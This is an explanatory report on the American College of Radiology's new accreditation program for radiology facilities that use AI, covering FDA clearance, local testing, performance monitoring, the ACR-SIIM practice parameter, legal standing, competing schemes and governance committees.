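# The American College of Radiology's accreditation program for AI in radiology facilities

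## What the ACR launched and the problem it addresses

The American College of Radiology (ACR) is the main professional society in the United States for radiologists, the physicians who interpret X-rays, CT and MRI scans and other medical images. On December 1, 2026, it announced what it described as the world's first accreditation program for radiology facilities that use artificial intelligence. Accreditation is a formal judgment by an outside body that a facility meets a published standard. The ACR will judge the facility, such as a hospital's imaging department, rather than the software. It will assess how staff choose AI tools, bring them into patient care, monitor them and decide who is responsible for them.

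The American College of Radiology (ACR) will start the program with 10 pilot sites in early 2027, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026). The announcement lists six areas for assessment. Governance concerns who may approve a tool, who oversees it and who can withdraw it. Security and privacy covers the patient data the software handles. Technical integration concerns whether the right scans reach the tool and whether its results return to the right place. Local acceptance testing means trying a tool on the facility's own patients and scanners, against targets the staff set beforehand. The last two areas are staff training and continuous performance monitoring. Facilities must also keep an inventory of the AI they run. The program builds on a practice parameter, an ACR policy document on how a kind of imaging work should be done.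 The ACR wrote it with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine and approved it in May 2026.

The ACR's accreditation program will cover imaging AI regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as well as certain applications that the FDA does not regulate as devices. The FDA has authority only over software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. Congress has excluded several kinds of health software from that definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), including software for administrative support, keeping patient records, and advising clinicians in a way that lets them check the basis of the advice themselves.

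Tessa Cook, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania who chairs the ACR's Commission on Informatics, said in the announcement that "deploying an AI solution is only the beginning." The FDA decides whether a company may sell a product, but what happens after a hospital installs it is largely up to the hospital. Accreditation has been one of radiology's main quality-control tools for decades. Yet the specialty had no accreditation program for AI when David Larson of Stanford University, who chairs the ACR's Commission on Quality and Safety, and his co-authors called for one, as Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program* reported in March 2025.

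### What imaging AI does

Developers build an imaging AI model by tuning a program's internal settings on many example images. Given a new scan, the model returns an output such as a score, a mark on the image, a measurement or a passage of text. Most products do one narrow job.

Triage software, for example, sorts urgent scans from routine ones. When a patient in the emergency department has a head CT, the scan goes to the hospital's image archive and, at the same time, to a server that runs the AI. If the output suggests bleeding in the brain, the software moves the scan up the radiologist's worklist or sends an alert. The radiologist still reads every scan, so a scan with a bleed that the software misses is read in the usual order. A false alarm moves other patients' scans down the list.

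Detection software marks places in an image that deserve a second look, such as a possible lung nodule. Diagnostic software also assesses what the finding is. Measurement software reports the size of a tumor or the volume of an organ, which a radiologist would otherwise measure by hand. The differences matter because the FDA permits a product for a stated use. A radiologist who assumes a scan is normal because a triage tool did not flag it is using the tool for diagnosis, which its maker may never have tested it to do. The draft *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that went to the American College of Radiology's Council advises against this unless the practice has made an informed decision to go beyond the labeled use.

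Software that drafts the radiologist's report is newer. In June 2026 Aidoc announced that First Read, which analyzes chest X-rays and writes preliminary report text, had received the FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation gives a device priority in the FDA's review but does not permit its sale. The FDA has given it to more than 1,200 devices of all kinds since 2016. The Congressional Research Service wrote in the same month that the agency did not appear to have authorized any device that uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots.

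There are many products of the narrower kinds. In *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), the consultancy IntuitionLabs counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices after its update of September 4, 2026. The FDA authorized 42 of them in the two decades to 2015, 226 in 2023 and 335 in 2025. Radiology accounts for about three quarters of the total, or a little over 1,200 products. Some sources give lower totals, such as the Congressional Research Service's figure of about 1,450 in June 2026, chiefly because the FDA adds devices to the list some time after it authorizes them. Even the newest count is probably too low, because FDA staff compile the list by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries and can miss products whose summaries don't use such terms.

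An accredited facility would not have to answer for all of these products. The FDA's list includes AI inside scanners, and five scanner makers (GE HealthCare, Siemens Healthineers, Philips, Canon and United Imaging) hold 342 of the radiology authorizations. The practice parameter excludes AI that helps to acquire or reconstruct images. If the accreditation program does the same, it will not cover a good part of the FDA's list.

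### What FDA clearance establishes

About 97% of the AI devices on the FDA's list reached the market through 510(k) clearance, a procedure for moderate-risk products. The manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a comparable device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in their technological characteristics must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The manufacturer submits supporting test results, and the FDA usually decides within 90 days of review time, though the median wait from submission to clearance for AI products in 2025 was 142 days.

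The remaining 3% went through two other routes. A novel product of low or moderate risk that has no predicate can go through De Novo classification, and later products can then use it as a predicate. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to produce clinical evidence. About 0.4% of AI devices have gone through premarket approval.

FDA clearance gives a hospital real evidence about an AI tool. AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*, published when the list had 950 entries, carried the FDA's statement that the listed products have passed a focused review of safety and effectiveness, which includes whether the manufacturer's study was diverse enough for the intended use. A hospital that buys a cleared tool also receives instructions for use, which describe the intended patients and how the tool performed on the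 images in the manufacturer's study.

A hospital does not know whether the figures from the manufacturer's study hold in its own building. The study may not have included the hospital's scanner model, or may have included few patients like the ones it treats. The FDA does not examine this, because it reviews a product for the whole country, not for each hospital.

Another gap appears after a device is cleared. The Congressional Research Service points out that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same afterwards, while developers expect to revise AI products throughout their life. Ordinarily, a significant change requires a new submission. Since a change of law in 2022, a manufacturer can instead include a "predetermined change control plan" in its original application, describing the changes it intends to make and how it will test each one. Once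 the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. One industry analysis counted 295 AI devices cleared in 2025, of which 30 had such a plan. A hospital using one of these products may legally be running a version that no FDA reviewer has examined, although a reviewer did examine the plan for changing it. Even a product that never changes can lose accuracy when the images it analyzes change, which radiologists call drift.

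*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) searched a public trial registry and the medical literature for studies of every AI device that the FDA had authorized up to December 5, 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 had a link to a registered prospective trial, which enrolls patients and follows them forward. Twelve had posted results, and three had a study that measured patient outcomes such as deaths, complications or hospital readmissions. Most of the studies Lunde found were observational, with small and rather uniform groups of patients. An earlier review of 691 cleared devices, which IntuitionLabs cites, found that only 1.6% cited data from a randomized trial and that manufacturers eventually recalled 5.8%, mostly for software defects.

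Manufacturers test their products before clearance, and the FDA's public summaries omit most of what they submit, so a device can have supporting data without a registered trial. Patient outcomes are also a demanding standard for a tool that measures liver volume. Still, Lunde's count undercuts the assumption that somebody else has already shown a cleared tool to be good for patients, because nearly all of these tools have no published study showing that.

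### How to state a tool's accuracy

Facilities and manufacturers describe how well a tool works using four quantities, defined here with an invented example. Suppose a hospital runs a tool for brain bleeds on head scans from 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a bleed. The prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease, is 5%.

Suppose the tool flags 45 of those 50 scans. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased cases it flags, is 90%. It wrongly flags 57 of the 950 scans without a bleed and leaves the other 893 unflagged, so its specificity, the share of disease-free cases it leaves unflagged, is 94%. But radiologists experience the tool through its alerts, and 45 of the 102 they receive are correct. This share, 44%, is the positive predictive value (PPV). It falls as the disease becomes rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

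Software of this type usually computes a score for each scan and flags the scan when the score passes a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more bleeds but also raises more false alarms, so sensitivity rises as specificity falls. A buyer can therefore learn little from either figure in a sales brochure without the other and the prevalence of bleeds among the patients tested.

### Why the same tool can perform differently elsewhere

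People often treat sensitivity as a fixed property of the software, like the weight of a machine. It is really a property of the software together with a set of patients and images. Imagine that a tool finds 98% of large bleeds and 70% of small ones. If four fifths of the bleeds in the manufacturer's study were large, the study will report a sensitivity of about 92%. Install the identical tool in a hospital where half the bleeds are small, and its sensitivity is 84%. Nothing has gone wrong with the software, and no one misreported anything. (The percentages are again invented, but the arithmetic holds for any tool that finds some cases harder than others.)

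Differences between scanners can also affect an AI tool's results. The ACR's draft asks physicians who use AI to understand how the scanner's make and model, the scanning protocol, the image reconstruction method and image quality may each affect the result. When a hospital lowers its radiation dose or buys software that reduces grain in CT images, it changes the images its AI tools receive. The new images may look better to a radiologist but be unlike anything in the tool's training data. If they raise or lower the tool's scores and the cut-off stays the same, its sensitivity and specificity change too. The staff who altered the scanner may not know that a detection tool uses its images, which is one reason the ACR wants medical physicists, the specialists who look after imaging equipment, to help validate AI.

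The ACR also lists age, gender, race and ethnicity among the patient characteristics that may influence a tool's performance, and it gives children particular attention. Many hospitals scan adults and children on the same machines, and a careless routing rule can send a child's scan to a tool that its maker tested only on adults. In a 2023 article on FDA labeling, which the ACR cites in its draft, Nelson and colleagues wrote that early clinical experience had raised concerns about inconsistent performance across patient populations.

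Larson and his co-authors wrote that it had "become clear" that an AI tool's performance in the real world can differ from its performance in premarket testing. Cook made the same argument to a conference of imaging specialists in June 2026, in a talk that AuntMinnie's *SIIM* covered. Both statements about the gap come from officers of the society that runs the accreditation program, so they are not disinterested, and neither includes an estimate of its size. Local testing would be useful even if the average gap were small, because a facility needs to know how its own tool performs on its own scanners. Even a well-measured average across other hospitals would not be enough to show this.

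Well before it offered accreditation, the ACR held that even an FDA-cleared AI product needs a local test to ensure that it works safely and as intended. It took this position when it introduced ARCH-AI, an earlier scheme that recognizes facilities for following good practice, as Healthcare Innovation's *American College of Radiology Develops AI Quality Assurance Program* reported in June 2024.

### Who checks a tool after the sale

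Keith Dreyer, chief science officer of the ACR's Data Science Institute, told Utano and Hudnall of the ACR's own press that the FDA has not developed surveillance of these algorithms once they are on the market. He said radiologists therefore have to find out how accurate the models are in practice.

AI devices are subject to the same general controls as other medical devices, including adverse event reporting. But these reports are a weak way to catch inaccurate AI. When a triage tool misses a bleed and the radiologist finds it twenty minutes later, no part has broken and perhaps no patient has been injured, so nobody has much reason to write to the FDA. A tool could miss one bleed in four for a year without anyone filing a report. To discover the problem, someone has to compare the tool's outputs with the radiologists' findings across many scans, and only the facility has both.

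Federal officials know about the problem. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use. Congress, in its appropriations for fiscal 2026, ordered the agency to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee devices after deployment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already recommended in 2024 that the FDA identify the changes in law it would need. Others hold that the agency's existing powers are sufficient and flexible enough. That flexibility could also reduce oversight, because the FDA can exempt a type of moderate-risk device from 510(k) review, and an exemption for several types of radiology AI has been under consideration. If the agency granted it, buyers would know less about those products when they bought them, and hospitals would have to rely more on their own testing.

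Enrollment in the ACR's existing programs gives a rough idea of how many facilities do such testing now. Cook said in June 2026 that 26 health systems with 171 facilities had enrolled in Assess-AI, a registry in which the ACR compares AI outputs with radiologists' reports and lets each facility compare itself with others. ARCH-AI had enrolled 22 health systems with 965 facilities, according to Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*. The two programs have similar numbers of health systems, but ARCH-AI has more than five times as many facilities. This may be partly because their requirements differ. For ARCH-AI, a health system can attest to good practice for all its sites at once, but for Assess-AI, it has to connect a site's computers to the registry before any results can be sent.

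Neither number is a complete count. Some hospitals surely test and monitor their AI without telling the ACR, and a facility enrolled in the registry may be sending data on only one of the ten AI tools it uses. The ACR's own guidance is also voluntary. In the preamble to its practice parameters, the ACR states that they are educational tools, not inflexible rules, and that it does not intend them to set a legal standard of care.

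## How the standard was built and what applicants can expect

### ARCH-AI, a scheme built on attestation

The ACR began with a program much less demanding than accreditation. On June 26, 2024, it launched the ACR Recognized Center for Healthcare-AI (ARCH-AI), which the ACR (2024) called the first national quality assurance program for AI in radiology facilities. A facility compares its practice with a list of criteria, fixes what falls short, and then formally attests that it complies. In return, it gets a badge to display in its waiting room, which the ACR hopes will reassure patients, insurers and referring physicians.

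According to ACR's *Site Attestation Information*, a facility needs a governance group with at least a clinical champion and a technical lead, an inventory of the AI models in use, and a checkpoint with its cybersecurity or compliance staff before a tool goes live. It must document what each tool is for and which exams go to it, and periodically check whether the tool is serving that purpose. Local experts need a documented process for judging each model on the facility's own data. Users must get training and the manufacturer's instructions. The facility must also have a way to monitor its models and must register for Assess-AI, the ACR's registry.

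None of these criteria sets a number, so a facility that tries a tool on 20 scans meets the testing criterion as fully as one that tries it on 2,000. *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) explains that the ACR left the criteria open on purpose, so that organizations could fit them to their own circumstances. That was a sensible way to start, since few practices in 2024 had enough experience to say how much testing was needed. As a result, recognition shows only that a facility has declared it has a process, and an outsider can't tell from the badge whether that process catches problems.

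Registering for Assess-AI is one of the ARCH-AI criteria, so the gap in enrollment between the two gives some reason for concern about relying on attestation. Some health systems may have registered but not yet connected all their hospitals. But a reviewer who asked each facility for its registry data would presumably find that many had none, and attestation doesn't require anyone to request it.

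Demand has been growing nonetheless. Radiology Business reported that more than 50 other health systems were in the pipeline and that over 20 outside the United States had approached the ACR about similar programs. The ACR introduced an international version in 2025, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Global AI and Quality Care Discussed by ACR Leaders at World*. The first foreign sites gained recognition in 2026. The ACR named Inselspital, the university hospital in Bern, Switzerland, as the first participant outside the United States.

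The radiology department at LMU University Hospital in Munich followed in June as the first in the European Union. The hospital's press release, *LMU Radiology Receives First EU-Wide Certification for the Safe and Quality-Assured Use* (2026), presented the recognition as a certification that confirms safe use of AI. Attestation falls well short of confirming that, although the department may well use AI safely. Other people who see the badge will probably also take it as confirmation of safe use.

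### The 2025 road map

The ACR always meant ARCH-AI to be an interim program. *The Road Map for ACR Practice Accreditation for Radiology Artificial Intelligence*, published in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology* in 2025, sets out the route to formal accreditation. Larson and Bhargavan-Chatfield wrote it with Michael Tilkin; Laura Coombs, who leads the ACR's Data Science Institute; and Christoph Wald, who then chaired the ACR's Commission on Informatics.

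They gave two conditions for starting an accreditation program in any new technology, Radiology Business reported. Enough practices must already use the technology for the ACR to know what good performance, adequate staffing and sound policies look like, and enough people must have the expertise to review others. Under its own procedural rules, the ACR also cannot accredit a kind of work until it has a practice parameter or technical standard for that work. So ARCH-AI would supply the experience needed to inform a practice parameter, which would then become the basis for accreditation in about 2027.

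The ACR has a fair case on the first condition, wide adoption. In a 2026 column for ACR members, Cook wrote that nearly 90% of the members the ACR surveyed used some form of AI in practice. People who use AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it, but even a much lower figure would count as wide adoption.

The supply of qualified reviewers is less certain. Thousands of radiologists can judge the quality of an abdominal CT scan, but a reviewer judging whether a hospital properly tested its AI bleed detector needs to have run such a test and to know enough statistics to recognize when a result is based on too few cases. Most people with that experience work at the large health systems that adopted AI early. The pilot has only 10 sites and may serve partly to train reviewers as well as to test the criteria.

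### From a draft to a practice parameter

A committee chaired by Tessa Cook, with ten members from the ACR and three from the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), wrote the practice parameter. The ACR released a draft in 2025 and invited comments until September 26, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR issues draft of AI practice parameters, technical standards* (2025). A second committee then reviewed the comments.

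Two versions of the text are available, and their differences show where the pressure for changes came from. The American College of Radiology (ACR) posted the earlier version with its committee and reference lists still blank, and it is probably close to the draft that members commented on. The later version went to the ACR's Council, the body of member representatives that votes on policy, as Resolution 13.

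The earlier draft called for a mechanism to track performance, which is roughly what ARCH-AI calls for. The later draft calls for continuous monitoring, with periodic reports on accuracy, drift, results in subgroups of patients and whether the right exams reach the tool. It also calls for practices to decide who has the authority to take a tool offline, which the earlier draft did not address. The earlier draft encouraged further training once a tool had been in use for some time, while the later one requires it after each new version or change of intended use.

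The first version had little about children, but the second includes them in its passages on selection, testing, training, monitoring and patient portals. It also adds a passage on what staff should do when the AI is down.

The committee dropped a rule in the earlier draft that kept a physician who proposes a tool off the governance group, and under the later draft a member may propose a tool but should withdraw from the decision. A practice with six radiologists could hardly have followed the original rule, since the person most interested in AI is usually the one who volunteers for the governance group.

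The later text is more demanding and closer to something a reviewer could check, but it still has no pass marks. The ACR lets each practice choose its own measures of acceptable performance, which the practice must agree on before it starts testing.

The Council approved the parameter at its annual meeting in Washington in early May 2026. SIIM (2026) described it as an operating manual for AI in clinical work. The Council considered 56 resolutions, adopted 52 and sent four back, according to the ACR (2026). Under the ACR's usual schedule, a parameter approved in May takes effect on October 1 and comes up for review within five years. AI products change faster than that, and the authors expect to revise the text as the products change.

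This section and the sections on each task describe the parameter as written in the Resolution 13 draft. The adopted wording may differ in places. The ACR's criteria for its pilot sites may also differ from the parameter.

### What the parameter covers and leaves out

The parameter applies to software that processes images for patient care and that the FDA regulates as a medical device in its own right. This includes software for triage, detection, diagnosis and measurement. The parameter also applies to AI that the FDA does not currently regulate, including generative AI, whether the software works on images or only on text.

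The American College of Radiology's parameter does not cover AI for 3D printing, AI that helps to acquire or reconstruct images (such as software that shortens an MRI scan), or AI used solely for business processes such as billing and scheduling. So it applies when a hospital uses a language model to draft the impression at the end of a radiology report, but not when the hospital uses a similar model to turn the finished report into billing codes.

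The parameter does not cover a hospital's choice of reconstruction software for its CT scanners. But when the hospital tests a detection tool, the parameter calls for including low-dose images and images already processed by other AI, if the hospital uses them. Staff therefore need to know about the reconstruction software to test the detection tool.

The two drafts also define this exclusion differently. The earlier draft excluded any AI that runs only on a scanner, while the later one bases the exclusion on what the software does. A detection program built into a portable X-ray machine was excluded under the earlier draft but is not on the later draft's list of exclusions. It may still not be covered by the parameter, because the included category is stand-alone software. An applicant with such a machine may want to ask the ACR.

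### What the Council has approved and what is pending

In May 2026, the Council adopted the parameter and approved what Cook called the "exploration and development" of AI accreditation, but it did not approve a finished program. A committee then began work on the program. The road map had anticipated Council approval in spring 2027, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *American College of Radiology to establish AI accreditation program*.

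Imaging Technology News reported the December announcement as a launch. That fits the earlier timetable if the pilot counts as development and the Council votes on the full program at its 2027 meeting. Resolutions for that meeting are due February 1, 2027, and the ACR will hold online hearings on practice parameters on April 6 and 8. If the Council does vote then, it may have little evidence from the pilot, which will have run for a few months at most. A facility outside the ten should probably not plan to apply before the summer.

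The future of ARCH-AI is also unsettled. Larson and his co-authors expected the ACR to retire it once accreditation exists. The ACR was still promoting it in late June 2026, when Wald presented its international version at a conference in London, as Utano and Hudnall reported, and in late November ACR's *ARCH-AI* still described the scheme as current. The ACR has practical reasons to keep it for a while. Ten pilot sites cannot replace a scheme with 965 facilities, the hospitals abroad have only just joined, and another ACR program gives facilities credit for ARCH-AI recognition. Facilities that have done the work for ARCH-AI would not lose much if it closed, because the governance group, the inventory and the testing process all carry over to accreditation.

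### How the ACR accredits a scanner

According to Cook, more than 37,000 practices and modalities (types of imaging equipment) have earned ACR accreditation. In the CT process, which is typical, a facility applies online and pays a fee based on how many scanners it has. It reports the qualifications of its radiologists, technologists and medical physicist, and shows that the physicist tests the equipment every year.

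The facility then has about 45 days to send in two sets of images for each scanner. For the first set, it picks examples of its good work from its own patients. The second set shows a phantom, a test object whose exact contents the ACR knows. Radiologists from other practices score the patient images, and medical physicists score the phantom images and check the radiation dose. MRI accreditation works the same way, but it uses a different phantom and there is no radiation dose to measure.

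A facility that passes is accredited for three years. One that fails can correct the problem and submit new images, or appeal and ask the ACR to review the original ones again. After repeated failures, it must usually show what it has changed before trying again. The ACR also sends teams to visit some accredited facilities, which gives the others a reason to keep their records in order between applications.

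Many of these verdicts are hard to dispute because reviewers check an image of a phantom for known objects. The traditional mammography phantom is a small block containing nylon fibers, clusters of specks, and lumps, which stand in for the signs of breast cancer. To pass, the image must show at least four fibers, three clusters and three lumps, and the dose must be no more than 3 milligrays. Two reviewers may still disagree about whether a faint fiber counts.

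AI has no equivalent of a phantom, the standard object that facilities scan to test their imaging equipment. If the ACR sent every applicant the same few hundred scans with known answers, the results would be much the same at every facility running the same version of the same product. The test would therefore measure the product, not how it performs on the facility's own patients and scanners, which is the reason for accrediting facilities. Reviewers will have to rely mostly on documents, and on whether those documents describe what the facility actually does.

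### What an AI applicant will probably have to show

The best available guide to how the ACR will read such documents is its Diagnostic Imaging Center of Excellence program, which recognizes facilities that exceed its ordinary requirements. The ACR added AI to the program's criteria in 2025, and its *Guidance on Evaluating Advanced Criteria* sets two levels. For the first, a facility needs only active ARCH-AI recognition. For the second, it must show its surveyor a working system for monitoring diagnostic AI, with the monitoring data, the thresholds it set, and evidence of what it did, or plans to do, when a tool fell short. AI that the facility installed but never monitored earns no credit at this level. The surveyor also looks for a record of cases in which the AI's result differed from the radiologist's, and for a person responsible for the system.

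Suppose a hospital's bleed detector agreed with its radiologists on 96% of scans in March and 91% in June. Under ARCH-AI, the hospital could truthfully attest that it has a monitoring mechanism. A surveyor at the second level would ask whether 91% was below the hospital's own threshold, who noticed the drop, and what that person did next. If the hospital had set no threshold, it would fail on that point even if the drop was harmless.

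AI accreditation will probably work more like this second level than like ARCH-AI. The parameter already lists the records a practice should keep for each tool, including the version number, the plan and results of the local test, the training logs and the monitoring data. A facility could prepare by checking which of these records it has for the tools it already runs. For tools installed some years ago, the record of the original test is likely to be the hardest to find, because often nobody ran that test.

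The ACR has announced the number of pilot sites, the start date, the areas of assessment and the requirement to keep an inventory. It does not seem to have published the fee, the length of the accreditation cycle, the pass mark, the procedure for appeals or the role of site visits. It also does not seem to have said whether reviewers will examine every tool or a sample, which matters a great deal to a hospital that runs 15 of them.

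The three-year cycle would be an awkward fit for AI. A CT scanner changes little in three years, but if a manufacturer updates an AI tool every quarter, the hospital will install a dozen new versions between reviews. The ACR could shorten the cycle, ask for an annual report, or rely on the monitoring data that a facility sends to a registry.

That last option would be the cheapest for the ACR, but it raises a possible conflict of interest. The ACR writes the standard, will judge who meets it, and runs Assess-AI, the registry the standard cites as an example of how to compare performance. The standard does allow other qualified registries, and the program's claim to independence would be stronger if a facility could pass just as easily with one of those.

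### What gives accreditation its force

Most American imaging facilities outside hospitals had a financial reason to seek accreditation. Under the Medicare Improvements for Patients and Providers Act of 2008, Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people, stopped paying unaccredited suppliers for advanced imaging in January 2012. Advanced imaging here means CT, MRI and nuclear medicine, including PET. The rule applies to physicians' offices and independent imaging centers, but not to hospitals. It covers the technical part of the payment, which is for the scan itself, but not the radiologist's fee for reading it. The ACR is one of several accreditors that Medicare accepts.

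The law is stricter for mammography. Since October 1994, the Mammography Quality Standards Act has required facilities to have a federal certificate to operate lawfully, and they must be accredited to get one. An imaging center that loses its CT accreditation loses Medicare revenue, but it has to stop doing mammograms if it loses its mammography accreditation.

Neither law attaches any consequence to how a facility manages AI. An imaging center with an accredited CT scanner can run an untested AI tool on every scan and still collect its full Medicare payment. AI accreditation will therefore start without a federal financial incentive, and facilities will have to seek it for other reasons, such as their reputation, their dealings with insurers and hospital boards, or what they learn from the review.

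Voluntary programs sometimes become compulsory. The ACR began accrediting mammography in 1987, and Congress made accreditation a legal requirement five years later. CT and MRI accreditation were also voluntary before the 2008 act. AI accreditation could become compulsory too, though lawmakers would first want evidence that accredited facilities use AI better than others, and the pilot has not yet produced any. Insurers could require it sooner by writing it into their contracts.

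The practice parameter carries some weight in court but is not binding. Its preamble, which is standard in ACR parameters, includes the disclaimer about the legal standard of care and also cautions against using the parameter in lawsuits over a practitioner's decisions. A physician may reasonably depart from the parameter, and one who departs substantially might consider noting the reasons in the patient's record.

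The ACR cites two court decisions that differ somewhat in the weight they give its standards. In *Iowa Medical Society v. Iowa Board of Nursing* (2013), physicians' groups challenged rules that let some nurses supervise fluoroscopy, a form of live X-ray imaging. The Iowa Supreme Court refused to treat an ACR technical standard as a national rule on who may do such work, because the ACR itself calls its standards educational. In *Stanley v. McCarver* (2003), an Arizona case, a radiologist read a job applicant's chest X-ray for an employer, and the applicant was never told about an abnormality. A concurring opinion in the appeals court accepted that ACR standards do not themselves establish the standard of care, but considered specialty societies' published guidelines useful in determining what a physician owes a patient.

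Because of the disclaimer, a lawyer for an injured patient cannot win simply by showing that a hospital ignored the parameter. But the lawyer can still call an expert to explain that the specialty's main professional society advises local testing, and then ask why the hospital did none.

Accreditation could help or hurt a facility's defense against a liability claim. Coombs and colleagues argue that a thorough record of tests, monitoring and corrections shows that an organization took reasonable care. But the same record would also show if a tool's accuracy had been falling for five months before anyone acted. A facility is probably still better off with the record, because without one it may not learn of the decline. The parameter states that practices and the physicians who use AI are liable for the care they give with it.

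### Whether it is the world's first

The ACR describes its program as the world's first accreditation program for radiology facilities that use AI. That claim depends on both "accreditation" and "radiology facilities". Without the second term it would be false, because URAC launched an accreditation for health care AI earlier, in 2025. URAC is an American nonprofit that accredits health plans, pharmacies and other health care organizations. Its AI accreditation has one track for organizations that develop AI and another for those that use it. A hospital could seek it for all its AI, including in radiology.

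The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, moved more slowly. In September 2025 it published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit whose members include health systems and technology companies. The guidance has seven elements, including governance, data security, quality monitoring and staff training, so it overlaps a lot with the ACR's list. It also encourages hospitals to report AI safety events confidentially. The two organizations said a voluntary certification would follow.

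ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for how organizations in any field manage AI. Independent auditors certify companies against it. An imaging company could be certified without a radiologist looking at its scans.

The ACR's own earlier work comes closest to undercutting the claim. AI is among the areas that ACR teams assess in the updated Center of Excellence program, and four sites had already been through that process by the time of the announcement. But AI is only one of the program's ten advanced criteria, and the teams assess an imaging center as a whole.

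| Scheme | What it judges | How | Began |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How any organization manages AI | Independent audit | December 2023 |
| ARCH-AI | A radiology facility's AI processes | The facility's own attestation | June 2024 |
| URAC | Health care organizations that develop or use AI | Accreditation review | 2025 |
| ACR Center of Excellence | A whole imaging center, with AI as one of ten advanced criteria | Survey and documents | AI added in 2025 |
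| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | A health care organization's use of AI | Guidance, with voluntary certification to follow | Guidance in September 2025 |
| ACR AI accreditation | How a radiology facility selects, deploys, monitors and governs AI | Outside review, details to come | Pilot in early 2027 |

The claim, as the ACR worded it, probably holds. For a hospital, the more practical question is which scheme to spend its time on. The ACR's reviewers should be more likely than a general accreditor's to notice if a hospital tested its lung nodule tool only on scans from its newest machine. The Joint Commission has wider reach because many hospitals rely on its accreditation to show that they meet Medicare's conditions for participation. If it moved its AI guidance from a voluntary certificate into that accreditation, those hospitals would have to comply whatever they thought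 of the ACR's program.

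## Setting up the governance group, the inventory and data protection

Before a facility can test or monitor an AI tool, it has to decide what results are acceptable and what to do if the tool falls short. The practice parameter assigns these decisions to the facility's governance group, a committee responsible for both purchased and in-house software.

### Who sits on the group

The American College of Radiology asks for at least one diagnostic imaging physician who can lead the group, whether or not that physician will use the tool. The other members should come from the jobs that AI affects, because each knows things the others don't. At a hospital considering a tool to detect brain bleeds on CT, for example, the medical physicist might know that one scanner will get new image-processing software in the spring. The IT specialist knows whether the server can return a result in two minutes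 or twenty. A data scientist can work out how many scans a local test needs, and the technologist who runs the scanner knows how often restless patients produce blurred images. An administrator handles the purchase. A lawyer or compliance officer checks whether the planned use falls within the FDA clearance and whether the contract protects patient data.

A practice with six radiologists will not have all these people, but the parameter lets one person fill several roles and lets the practice draw on its health system, a vendor or a regional collaborative. The practice might form a group of two radiologists, the lead technologist, and a practice manager who also handles compliance. The physicist who already tests the scanners each year could join when a tool depends heavily on image quality. The hospital that the practice serves could supply IT support, and an outside lawyer could review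 contracts. The data scientist's role is probably the hardest to fill. Vendors often offer to help, but a university department would be a safer choice because a vendor that designs the test of its own product has an interest in the result.

Large hospitals are more likely to have too many committees. Under the parameter, the radiology group is expected to work with any higher-level AI committee, but the two decide how to divide the work. Liao, Adelaine and colleagues describe one steering committee for all clinical AI at the University of Wisconsin's health system, with a sub-committee for each project. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes a committee of radiology and IT staff that answers to both the chair of radiology and the health system's chief information officer. Either arrangement can work if the hospital writes down which committee makes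 the final decision. Otherwise a request can sit for months while each committee waits for the other.

### Conflicts of interest and minutes

Requests for new tools should come from a qualified end-user, a licensed physician who could do the task without the AI and is trained to judge its output. A member of the governance group who requests a tool should not take part in the decision about it. Developers and manufacturers should not join the group's discussions of their own products.

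If a small practice's governance group has only one radiologist, and that radiologist must recuse themselves because they asked for the tool, nobody is left who can judge it clinically. A group therefore needs at least two radiologists, or an agreement with a neighboring practice to lend one.

The draft doesn't list the interests that members should declare. Consulting fees, shares and research money from the vendor are obvious candidates. A hospital can also have its own interest, for example if it helped develop the tool or gets a discount for showing it to other buyers. Recusing individual members doesn't remove the hospital's interest, so the group might ask an outsider to check the test results.

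The group should meet regularly and keep minutes of its decisions, the risks it accepts, and the conditions for going back to an earlier version or retiring a tool. A reviewer learns very little from the word "approved" alone. A better minute would record that the group approved the bleed detector for the emergency department but excluded the portable scanner because only four of the test scans came from it.

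### What hospitals have published about their committees

*Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology* (Cairns, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI board for radiology that Leeds Teaching Hospitals, a large public hospital group in England, set up. The board meets monthly and includes radiologists, radiographers (the British term for technologists), scientists, emergency physicians, managers, and IT and governance staff. It scores each product on a matrix adapted from *Implementation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a road map that Daye and colleagues published in 2022, and uses the total to decide which products to examine more closely. The scores also give the board a record of why it preferred one product to another, which helps when members leave. Cairns and colleagues acknowledge that parts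 of the scoring are subjective, and the board is still working on numerical thresholds.

A group of 10 patients and members of the public advises the Leeds board, and has raised questions about who owns patient data and whether companies should receive it. The ACR's draft does not include patients among the roles on a governance group. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a review of published frameworks, recommends including them. A facility could add a patient member at little cost, and radiologists and IT staff may not think to ask the questions raised in Leeds.

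Cairns and colleagues say the board has shortened the time it takes to deploy approved tools. But they don't report how many requests the board received, how many it approved or rejected, or how long decisions took, so readers can't tell how selective or fast it is. Such figures seem to be rarely published, although any committee that keeps proper minutes could compile them quickly. The ACR could ask its 10 pilot sites for them.

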